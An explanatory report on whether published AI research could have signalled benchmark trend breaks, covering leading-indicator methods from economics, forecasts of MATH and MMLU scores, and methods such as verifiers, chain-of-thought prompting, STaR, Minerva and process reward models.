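# Published research as a leading indicator of benchmark trend breaks

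## What a benchmark trend break is, and what counts as advance notice

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score that any system has publicly reached by a given date. Forecasters often fit a curve to past frontier scores and extend it into the future, a method known as trend extrapolation. A trend break is a lasting jump in level, or a lasting change in slope, that a curve fitted to earlier frontier scores did not predict. Trend breaks happen occasionally, as they did for mathematics scores in 2022 and for scores on many tests in 2024.

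AI researchers publish much of what they find, sometimes well before anyone applies it at full scale. To make a research-based forecast, a forecaster reads these publications and estimates how much each new method will add to a benchmark score. Whether the forecaster could have predicted the trend breaks, and how early, depends on what counts as a break and what counts as advance notice.

### The main benchmarks

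*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored 43.9%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score roughly 89.8%.

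MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a single final answer that a program can check by exact match. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that the large language models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

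GSM8K, the easier mathematics test, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The OpenAI paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it.

SWE-bench tests software engineering. A system receives a code repository and a description of a real problem reported on GitHub, and it must edit the code so that a set of tests passes. The paper *SWE-bench* (2023) drew 2,294 such problems from 12 Python projects, and the best model its team tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Some problems had vague descriptions or tests that demanded one particular wording of the fix, so OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

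### Extending a line, and leaving it

In an invented example, the frontier score on a benchmark is measured every six months and comes to 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%. These scores fit the straight line 10 + 4*k* exactly, where *k* is the number of half-years since the first reading. Extrapolating this trend gives 26%, 30%, 34% and 38% for the next four readings. The table compares that forecast with two ways the scores might depart from it.

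| Half-years since first reading | Line extended | Jump in level | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| 6 | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| 7 | 38% | 46% | 54% |

After a jump in level, the score is 8 points above the old trend line and keeps climbing at the old pace of 4 points per half-year. After a change in slope, the pace doubles, so the gap to the old line grows from 4 points at the first new reading to 16 at the fourth. At the second new reading the score is 38% in both cases, so someone who saw only that reading could not tell which had happened. A year later, the score is 46% after the jump and 54% after the change in slope.

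The word "lasting" in the definition also matters. Suppose the score had jumped to 34% at the fourth half-year, stayed there for a year, and then risen to 38%. The old trend line would have caught up with it, so the jump would have been a record set early, not a trend break. It takes some time after a surprising score to tell which has happened.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests for a break by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves include a single straight line, a line with at most one breakpoint, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models (models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer) and one for all other models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its error in predicting the next six months,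 then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. On three of the four measures the pair of lines did best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep, which puts the break in 2024. On the fourth, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML, a single line did best, though Epoch had only about a year of data there from before reasoning models. The test is limited as a guide to forecasting breaks because, although it uses held-out data to measure how well each curve predicts, analysts drew the split between reasoning models and the rest only once reasoning models existed.

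People extrapolate benchmark scores by model size as well as over time. The 2021 MATH paper plotted accuracy against model size, assumed a fixed gain for every tenfold increase, and concluded that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to score 40%. Since nobody could build a model that large, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that progress on MATH would probably need new algorithms, and this caveat turned out to matter more than the parameter estimate. Model size was also a misleading guide on MMLU. GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, and a line through those scores would have put the 175-billion-parameter model at about the same level, some 18 points too low.

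Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* gives a rough estimate of how often unusually large improvements occur. Epoch modelled the size of successive world records in video-game speedrunning, where data are plentiful, and then applied the model to machine-learning benchmarks. It estimated that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times the size of recent ones, though it could not show conclusively that benchmarks follow the pattern. Trend breaks must be more common than that, because a tenfold improvement is a much stricter standard, but they are still rare enough that any count of them will be small.

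### Leading and coincident indicators

Economists studied advance notice long before AI forecasters did. In the mid-1930s, researchers at the US National Bureau of Economic Research began sorting economic statistics by when they move relative to booms and recessions. A leading indicator tends to change direction before the business cycle does, according to the *US LEI Chartbook* (2022) from The Conference Board, a business research group. A coincident indicator, such as employment or production, moves with the cycle and so measures it. The Conference Board publishes an index of each kind.

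The same distinction applies to papers. If a laboratory announces a new method and a record MATH score in the same document, the document is a coincident indicator. It may explain the break well, but a forecaster who reads it on the day it comes out learns the score and the reason together, with no advance notice. A leading paper has to appear before the score moves. It might show, for example, that a method works on an easier test or a small model before the large-scale result is available. The same paper can be coincident for one benchmark and leading for another. The GSM8K results that Cobbe and colleagues published in October 2021 were a coincident indicator for GSM8K and at most a hint about MATH, which is harder.

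Lead time is the time between a method's first publication and the trend break it contributed to. A false alarm is a published method that looked promising but was not followed by a trend break.

### Signals, breaks and false alarms

The best-developed way of scoring warning signs comes from research on currency crises. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart) monitors economic statistics country by country and treats any statistic that crosses a threshold as a warning that a crisis might follow within 24 months. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a Federal Reserve study that rebuilt and extended this system, sorts the outcomes into four cells. The table below adapts those cells, replacing economic statistics with published methods and crises with trend breaks.

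| | A trend break follows within the window | No trend break follows within the window |
|---|---|---|
| **A promising method is in print** | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| **No promising method is in print** | C: missed break | D: correct silence |

An indicator can be judged by the share of breaks that a signal preceded, A/(A+C), and by the share of signals that no break followed, B/(A+B). The complement of the second measure, A/(A+B), is the chance of a break once a signal has appeared, which is informative only when compared with the base rate, the chance of a break in any period. Edison also uses a noise-to-signal ratio, [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)], which compares how often the signal appears in quiet periods with how often it appears before a crisis. A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both, so it has no predictive value.

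An indicator can give a signal before most events and still be no use to a forecaster. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) scored 15 monthly indicators of currency crises. The gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates gave a signal before 86% of the crises, but the chance of a crisis after such a signal was 26.1%, slightly below the base rate, and the noise-to-signal ratio was 1.00. An overvalued exchange rate gave a signal before only 58% of crises, but its signals raised the chance of one from about 27% to 62%.

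Research papers carry this danger because machine-learning researchers publish promising methods all the time. Some promising method will have been in print before every break, so A/(A+C) will be near 100% even if papers have no predictive value. The useful information is in cells B and D, which are harder to fill in. An economist can set a threshold on the exchange rate, but no such number identifies a promising paper, so someone has to judge which papers were promising without looking at what came later.

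Cell B also depends on how long one waits. Edison calls the 24-month window somewhat arbitrary, but with no window at all, a paper from 2021 can be credited with predicting a break in 2024 or in 2030, and no paper can ever count as a false alarm. Economic forecasts raise the same problem. In December 2022, the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected a US recession beginning around the end of that year or early in 2023. According to *Leading Indicator Still Misleading*, from the investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, the Board's leading index fell for 23 months in a row to January 2024 while the coincident index reached a record high, and the Board then dropped its forecast. The business news programme Marketplace reported that the slowdown had not arrived after 19 months of warnings and asked whether the indicators were wrong or people had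 just not waited long enough, a question that can be settled only if the window is fixed beforehand.

The four cells do not show how long the lead was. In *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* (2000), Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky point out that a 24-month window counts a warning twelve months before a crisis the same as one a month before. They therefore also tabulated the average number of months between an indicator's first signal and the crisis. Lead time matters for benchmarks too, because a paper that precedes a record by four weeks does not help someone who had to file a forecast a year ahead.

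### The trap of hindsight

Signals chosen because they worked will always look reliable. Economists have debated for decades whether the US leading index is an example. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch found in 1991 that the index predicted industrial production well when they used its revised, historical version, but not when they used only the figures available at the time. They suspected that changes in the index's components were the reason, since its compilers choose components partly for their fit to the past. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, disagreed. They found that the index improved forecasts made with the data available at the time, even as its components changed. Both worked at the Conference Board, which publishes the index, and they conceded that they could not entirely rule out selection. The 1996 revision of the components,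 for example, had removed two false signals from the index's history.

Anyone who lists important AI methods in 2026 does so with hindsight, because the methods on the list are there because something came of them. Correcting for this means going back to what a reader could have known at each date, including the evidence that pointed the wrong way. In the MATH paper, for example, models that wrote out their steps before answering did worse on the test than models that answered at once, so a careful reader in March 2021 had grounds to doubt that written-out reasoning would help soon.

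Four kinds of published method are the main candidates for leading indicators of the later breaks. Two of them use a verifier, a model trained to judge whether a proposed solution is right.

- Self-taught reasoning means fine-tuning a model on those of its own written-out solutions that reached the right answer.
- Verifier-guided sampling means drawing many solutions from a model and keeping the one that a verifier scores highest, as Cobbe and colleagues did on GSM8K.
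- A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution or its final answer.
- An agent framework is software around a model that lets it use tools, see the results and act again over many steps; *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) cites SWE-agent, which works on SWE-bench problems, as an example.

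### How to judge a probabilistic forecast

A careful forecaster gives a range of outcomes with probabilities attached, as entrants did in a 2021 contest on MATH. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome's percentile is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below it. An outcome at the 50th percentile matches the median, and one at the 99th is surprisingly high.

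Suppose two people forecast the invented benchmark's score at the seventh half-year. One extends the trend line and gives a median of 38% with a 90% interval from 32% to 44%. The other has read about a new method and gives a median of 43% with a 90% interval from 30% to 56%. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a jump to 46% falls at about the 99th percentile of the first forecast and the 65th of the second, and the second forecaster put nearly five times as much probability near the true value as the first. If no break comes and the score is 38%, the first forecaster put more than twice as much probability there as the second. Reading the research improves the forecast when a break comes and worsens it otherwise, so a comparison that looks only at breaks will overstate its value.

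A forecaster who always predicts a score between 5% and 95% will seldom be wrong, but the forecast is useless. Narrower intervals are better as long as they are calibrated, meaning that 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. This is hard with benchmarks, because one change in how laboratories train models can raise scores on a dozen tests within a few months, and twelve misses with that shared cause are closer to one mistake than to twelve.

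## 2021 to June 2022: verifiers, written-out reasoning and self-taught reasoning

Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH benchmark in March 2021 and wrote that "scaling is not currently solving MATH", although larger models were improving almost automatically on most other text benchmarks. The best score, 6.9%, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics problems. The newer GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters but no such training, and scored 5.2% after seeing eight example problems with their answers.

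### What forecasters expected in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilistic forecasts. Entrants had until the end of September to forecast the frontier score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

The combined forecast for MATH was 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. The frontier score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025.

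The forecasters also underestimated MMLU, forecasting 57.1% when the result was about 68%, far out in the tail of their distribution. They came closer on the other two benchmarks, where progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to fool the classifier. Both large errors were on tests of language models, so the forecasters were not too cautious about AI in general.

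Entrants had almost no trend to extrapolate on MATH. The benchmark was six months old, it had only one recorded frontier score, and the MATH paper's curve against model size implied hardly any progress. A forecast of 12.7% was already more optimistic than the curve, since it assumed that the score would nearly double in nine months. Progress on other benchmarks was a reason to forecast higher. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year.

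The forecasts were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution an entrant could submit, but this was probably a small part of the reason. Eli Lifland, an entrant who had complained about the limit, thought it very likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile without it. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group chosen for its good record and its interest in AI, which used a tool that allowed any distribution. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for the MATH score in 2026, so it had given roughly a one-in-four chance to a higher score even four years later.

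Steinhardt had expected less progress than the contest's forecasters did. In August 2021 he wrote that he was surprised by a forecast above 50% for 2025, and that he was not sure even the top of his own range would have reached it. After the result, he acknowledged that the MATH forecasts, which he had thought aggressive, had not been aggressive enough. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse, since he was usually more optimistic about progress than his colleagues. Nobody had collected researchers' predictions in advance, so the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. One person, for example, had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

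### Verifiers

In October 2021, just after the contest closed, Cobbe and colleagues published a way to get more right answers out of a model without making it larger. A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has no mechanism for correcting what it has written, so an early slip often ruins the answer. If the model makes many attempts, some of them may avoid the slip. The method has four steps:

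1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and their human-written solutions. Two passes through the data are enough, because with more training the solutions it writes become too alike.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator, about 750,000 in all, and label each one correct or incorrect according to its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, on these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
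4. For each test problem, draw 100 solutions from the generator, score them all with the verifier, and return the one with the highest score.

This can work even when a model rarely solves a problem. If it succeeds on only 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one success. The hard part is then recognising the right solution, but Cobbe and colleagues argued that checking a solution is easier than writing one.

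*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned, a gain about equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. The paper also extended the fine-tuning results along a straight line, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MATH, and estimated that a model would need about 10^16 parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a verifier reached 81.5%, though a much larger model had written most of the training data.

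A forecaster would have had to weigh the method's limits. With few training problems, the verifier did not help. With more than 400 attempts per problem, the 6-billion-parameter model's score began to fall, since a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Labelling solutions by their final answer also marks as correct those that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. A small verifier with a large generator did much better than the reverse, and Cobbe and colleagues suggested that verifiers might be using fairly coarse cues. They still expected the method to work well on harder mathematics but did not test it on MATH.

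### Writing out the steps, and voting

The two mathematics papers gave conflicting evidence on written-out reasoning. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when it wrote out a solution and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. On MATH, writing out solutions had lowered the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that one mistake led the model into others, and said that writing out the steps could raise accuracy once models made fewer mistakes.

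*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, December 2021) traced the difficulty to the fixed amount of computation a language model does before it produces each token. A model that must answer at once has no more computation available for a long sum than for a short one. Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits could also solve some nine- and ten-digit sums, and larger models did better. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums.

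The method also helped on less mechanical tasks. A 137-billion-parameter model shown four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial had an accuracy of 8.8% without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. Results on real computer programs were mixed. With only 374 training tasks, models that first wrote out each step of a program predicted its output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for models that predicted it directly. The scratchpad did better only with more training data.

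In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that extra training was not always necessary. They put a few solved examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, and the model wrote out its reasoning on a new problem in the same style. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K and passed the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. That result comes from a later revision of the paper, since Google had not yet published PaLM in January. Wei and colleagues found that the ability appeared only in sufficiently large models.

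In March, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, described a method of prompting a model with written-out examples, drawing many different solutions, and taking the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method needs no verifier or further training, and it improved the results of all four models they tried.

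Voting and verifiers both use many attempts, but they succeed on different problems. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and gets the right answer 30 times, and no wrong answer comes up more than 15 times. A single attempt is wrong 70% of the time, but voting picks the right answer. If the right answer came up only twice, voting would almost certainly miss it, but a good verifier could still find it.

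### Self-taught reasoning

Prompting leaves the model unchanged, and training it to reason usually requires someone to write thousands of worked solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also published in March, trained a model on its own reasoning instead. The method starts with a large set of questions and answers and about ten examples with written-out reasoning. Prompted with these examples, the model writes reasoning and an answer for every question. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tune the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then have the improved model attempt all the questions again. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, and the process stops when the score levels off.

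On its own, this loop eventually stops improving the model, because the model never trains on the questions it fails. For those questions, the team gives the model the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. They call this step rationalization. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is "grocery cart". Working backwards from the hint, the model reasons that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. The team adds this reasoning to the training set without the hint, as if the model had produced it unaided.

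The filter is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let *x* be a question, *r* the model's reasoning, *ŷ* its answer and *y* the right answer, and let 1(*ŷ* = *y*) equal 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The expected number of right answers over all the questions is

J = Σ E[1(*ŷ* = *y*)]

and the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase it fastest is

∇J = Σ E[1(*ŷ* = *y*) · ∇ log p(*ŷ*, *r* | *x*)].

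If a solution's answer is wrong, its term is multiplied by zero, which has the same effect as removing the solution from the training set. Zelikman and colleagues say their method approximates this objective, partly because they draw only the model's most likely solution to each question.

They tested it on GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five possible answers each, so random guessing scores about 20%.

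| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted, with written-out reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Self-taught reasoning, no hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Self-taught reasoning, with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The CommonsenseQA result nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times as large. The GSM8K result beat direct fine-tuning but was about half the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues had obtained by training a model of the same size on human solutions. The hints added little on GSM8K. The method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and the team could not get it started with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. On multiple-choice questions, some bad reasoning passes the filter because the model can guess the right answer.

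The paper was a poor guide to some details of what came later. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied solutions instead of using the hint step made the model worse, because more right answers came from wrong reasoning. But *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several later versions that leave out the hints and draw more than two solutions per question. Zelikman and colleagues' proposal to use a majority vote in place of known answers, which would let the loop run on questions without an answer key, fared better. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2022, cites work by Huang and colleagues that used agreement between solutions in this way. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists many more methods based on the paper, including one that also trains a verifier on both right and wrong solutions. In spring 2022, though, a forecaster interested in MATH would have had little reason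 to give much weight to a method that scored 10.7% on grade-school problems.

### Minerva

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the contest's first forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started from PaLM and trained it further on technical text, mainly scientific papers and web pages with the mathematical notation intact. They gave it four worked examples in the prompt, had it write out its reasoning, and took a majority vote among its answers. They credited the earlier papers on scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and voting. The table gives MATH scores for three model sizes.

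| Parameters | PaLM | After technical training | After voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

At the largest size, the technical training added about 25 points and the vote about 17. Without them, PaLM scored only 8.8%, barely beating the old record despite its size. Minerva used neither a verifier nor self-taught reasoning, and a verifier might have raised its score further. With 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter model found the right answer at least once on 84.5% of problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that more than 68% remained after they removed answers that were right by luck, compared with 43.4% for the vote. They also checked whether the model had memorised the test, for instance by changing the wording or numbers of 20 problems, and found little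 evidence that it had.

Minerva was a coincident indicator for forecasters. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave 6.9% as the best previously published score, so the contest's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if it had resolved a day earlier.

### What a forecaster could have read

The table sets the publication of each method beside the contest's closing date, the end of September 2021.

| Published | Method | Source | Before the contest closed | Used in Minerva |
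|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Extra training on mathematics | Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with different data |
| October 2021 | Verifier-guided sampling | Cobbe and colleagues | No | No |
| December 2021 | Scratchpads | Nye and colleagues | No | Yes, through prompting |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | Wei and colleagues | No | Yes |
| March 2022 | Majority voting | Wang and colleagues | No | Yes |
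| March 2022 | Self-taught reasoning | Zelikman and colleagues | No | No |

Entrants could not have read any of the five later papers, but some of the ideas were already in print in less developed form. In July 2021, OpenAI researchers showed with Codex, a model that writes programs, that generating many solutions to a problem helps. In September, Shen and colleagues published *Generate & Rank*, which trains one model both to write and to rank solutions to word problems. Cobbe and colleagues called it closely related to their own work. An entrant who found the paper had at most a few weeks to act on it, and its problems were much easier than those in MATH.

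The MATH paper itself contained the most useful evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that extra training on a large collection of mathematics exercises raised accuracy about as much as a 130-fold increase in model size. Specialised training data was also the largest source of Minerva's gain. But adding questions and answers from a mathematics website to the exercises lowered one small model's score from 6.2% to 6.0%. A careful entrant could have concluded that good mathematical data mattered a great deal, but the paper gave no grounds for expecting 50% accuracy within a year.

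By the end of March 2022 all six papers in the table were available, and a forecaster who could revise had much better evidence. The one published test of written-out reasoning on MATH that had gone badly used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wei et al., Nye et al. and Zelikman et al. had all since reported that some kind of written-out reasoning worked only in models above a certain size. Hendrycks et al. had tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but left worked solutions out of the prompt for lack of space. The small model's result was therefore weak evidence about large models, and nobody had published a test on MATH of a large model prompted with worked solutions.

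A forecaster could have run that test. Lewkowycz and colleagues tried davinci-002, OpenAI's latest publicly available model, and it scored 19.1% on MATH without voting. Research published before the end of June also showed that voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, a factor of about 1.3. Applying the same ratio to 19.1% gives about 25%. This estimate is crude, because voting may not help equally on the two benchmarks. It is still twice the contest's forecast and above the level that entrants had considered extremely unlikely, but only half of Minerva's score.

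The rest of the gap came mainly from the technical training, and no paper announced that work before it was finished. The author lists offered a faint clue. Minerva's 14 authors included five people who had worked on scratchpads and one who had worked on self-taught reasoning, so a close reader could have guessed that Google had a group working on mathematical reasoning, but not how much training data the group had collected or when it would publish.

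## July 2022 to June 2023: a forecast built from papers, and process reward models

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Google published Minerva, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the frontier scores on MATH and MMLU on 30 June 2023. He also published his reasons, so readers can check both his numbers and whether the scores rose in the way he expected. He prepared the forecasts in a one-hour meeting of his research group, whose members listed considerations, looked up figures, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised them.

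For MATH, a system could write out its reasoning and train on anything except the test set. Its developer had to report the score in a paper or an official announcement. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases himself, though he conceded that being both forecaster and judge was awkward.

### What Google had left undone

Steinhardt looked first for improvements that Google could have made to Minerva but had not. The largest was a better way to choose the final answer. Minerva used majority voting, and the most common answer was often wrong even when one of the 256 attempts was sound. The figures that Lewkowycz and colleagues published imply that a perfect method of choosing would have raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by about 25 points, without any change to the model. Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points.

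He also thought that Google had trained Minerva too little. The largest version saw 26 billion tokens of a 38.5-billion-token technical dataset, less than one full pass. PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, had the same problem. DeepMind had shown in March 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that laboratories were training models on too little text for their size, and Steinhardt judged Chinchilla about as good as a PaLM-style model four times as large. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters, an 8.7-fold increase, had added about 7 points to Minerva's score. If the score rises with the logarithm of model size, a fourfold increase would add 7 × log 4 / log 8.7, or about 4.5 points, and Steinhardt's estimate was 4.

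| Possible improvement | Steinhardt's estimate, in points on MATH |
|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among many attempts | 8, at most 25 |
| More training on technical text | About 5 |
| A base model trained on enough text for its size | About 4 |
| Better prompting for written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | About 2 |

The central figures add up to between 22 and 24 points, but he did not expect every improvement to happen. If Google or another large organisation tried to raise the score, he thought there was a 25% chance of a gain below 14 points (a score of 64%), a 50% chance of a gain below 21 points (71%) and an 80% chance of a gain below 28 points (78%).

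His group also estimated that calculation errors, which seemed fairly easy to fix, made up about 30% of Minerva's mistakes, or 15 points of the total score. The estimate was probably optimistic. Lewkowycz and colleagues had classed 70 of 201 mistakes as calculation errors, but the smallest model had made those mistakes on problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved, so these problems were easier than the ones the largest model still got wrong.

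Verifiers and calculators might also help on MATH. On GSM8K, a verifier had added about 20 points to GPT-3's score and a calculator about 4 to PaLM's. Steinhardt doubted that an effective verifier for MATH would be easy to build, because its problems are much more varied than GSM8K's, and he was unsure whether anyone would seriously try within the year. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try a calculator if at least one industry lab published a paper on mathematics.

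### Extending the trend and counting papers

The frontier score on MATH rose from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, a pace Steinhardt put at 2.9 points a month. Twelve more months at that pace gives 50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%. (The interval was nearly 16 months, so the exact pace was about 2.7 points, which gives 83%.) He did not take the extrapolation literally, because it was a line through two points, the second of which was a sudden jump. On other benchmarks he had seen large early gains followed by slower ones. On one, scores rose from 67% to 86% within two months and then took another four to pass 90%. He guessed that MATH would improve 60% as fast as before, which gives 71%.

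This matches the median he got from his list of improvements, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He chose 60% rather than a lower figure because he thought many easy gains remained, and he had already counted those gains in the list.

A forecast also has to allow for a year in which nobody publishes anything relevant. Steinhardt counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced a language model with the best results across many tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of seeing *k* of them in a year follows the Poisson formula:

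P(*k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!

With λ = 1.7, the chance of no paper is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For large-scale papers on mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of neither appearing would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. He raised this to 12% because a year with few papers of one kind probably has few of the other, and because a new language model might appear without a good attempt at MATH.

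Steinhardt combined all this by judgement and arrived at a median of 71%. He then compared it with the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had opened on 4 July, and its median was 74%. He moved his median towards this, and his final forecast for MATH had a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

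MMLU had a longer record, and Steinhardt relied on it more. Chinchilla had the best score, 67.5%, and scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. But Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and score 74.2%. Nobody had built one, and Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would within the year. He started his forecast from 74.2% rather than 67.5%. Another 5 points from other improvements would give about 79%, and a year of growth at 75% of the earlier pace would give 85%. His median was 82%, with a 25% chance of a score above 89%.

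### Feedback on the answer or on the steps

Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers had learned only from final answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (November 2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared that approach with feedback on each step, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model.

Both kinds of reward model predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a solution, but they are trained on different labels. Suppose the third step of a four-step solution contains an error, but the fourth reaches the right answer anyway. An outcome reward model is trained to label all four steps correct because the final answer is correct. A process reward model is trained to label the first two correct and the last two incorrect. If the final answer had been wrong, the outcome reward model would have been trained to label all four steps incorrect,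 including the two sound ones.

Outcome labels cost almost nothing, since a program can compare answers. For process labels, Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it was false or if nobody could reach the right answer from it without undoing it. After cleaning the data, they had labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

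They then drew 96 solutions to each test problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. The reward model was used to weight the vote, so each answer received the sum of the scores of the solutions that reached it. The last column of the table gives the share of right answers whose reasoning contained at least one wrong step, according to human raters.

| Training of the model that writes solutions | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
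|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

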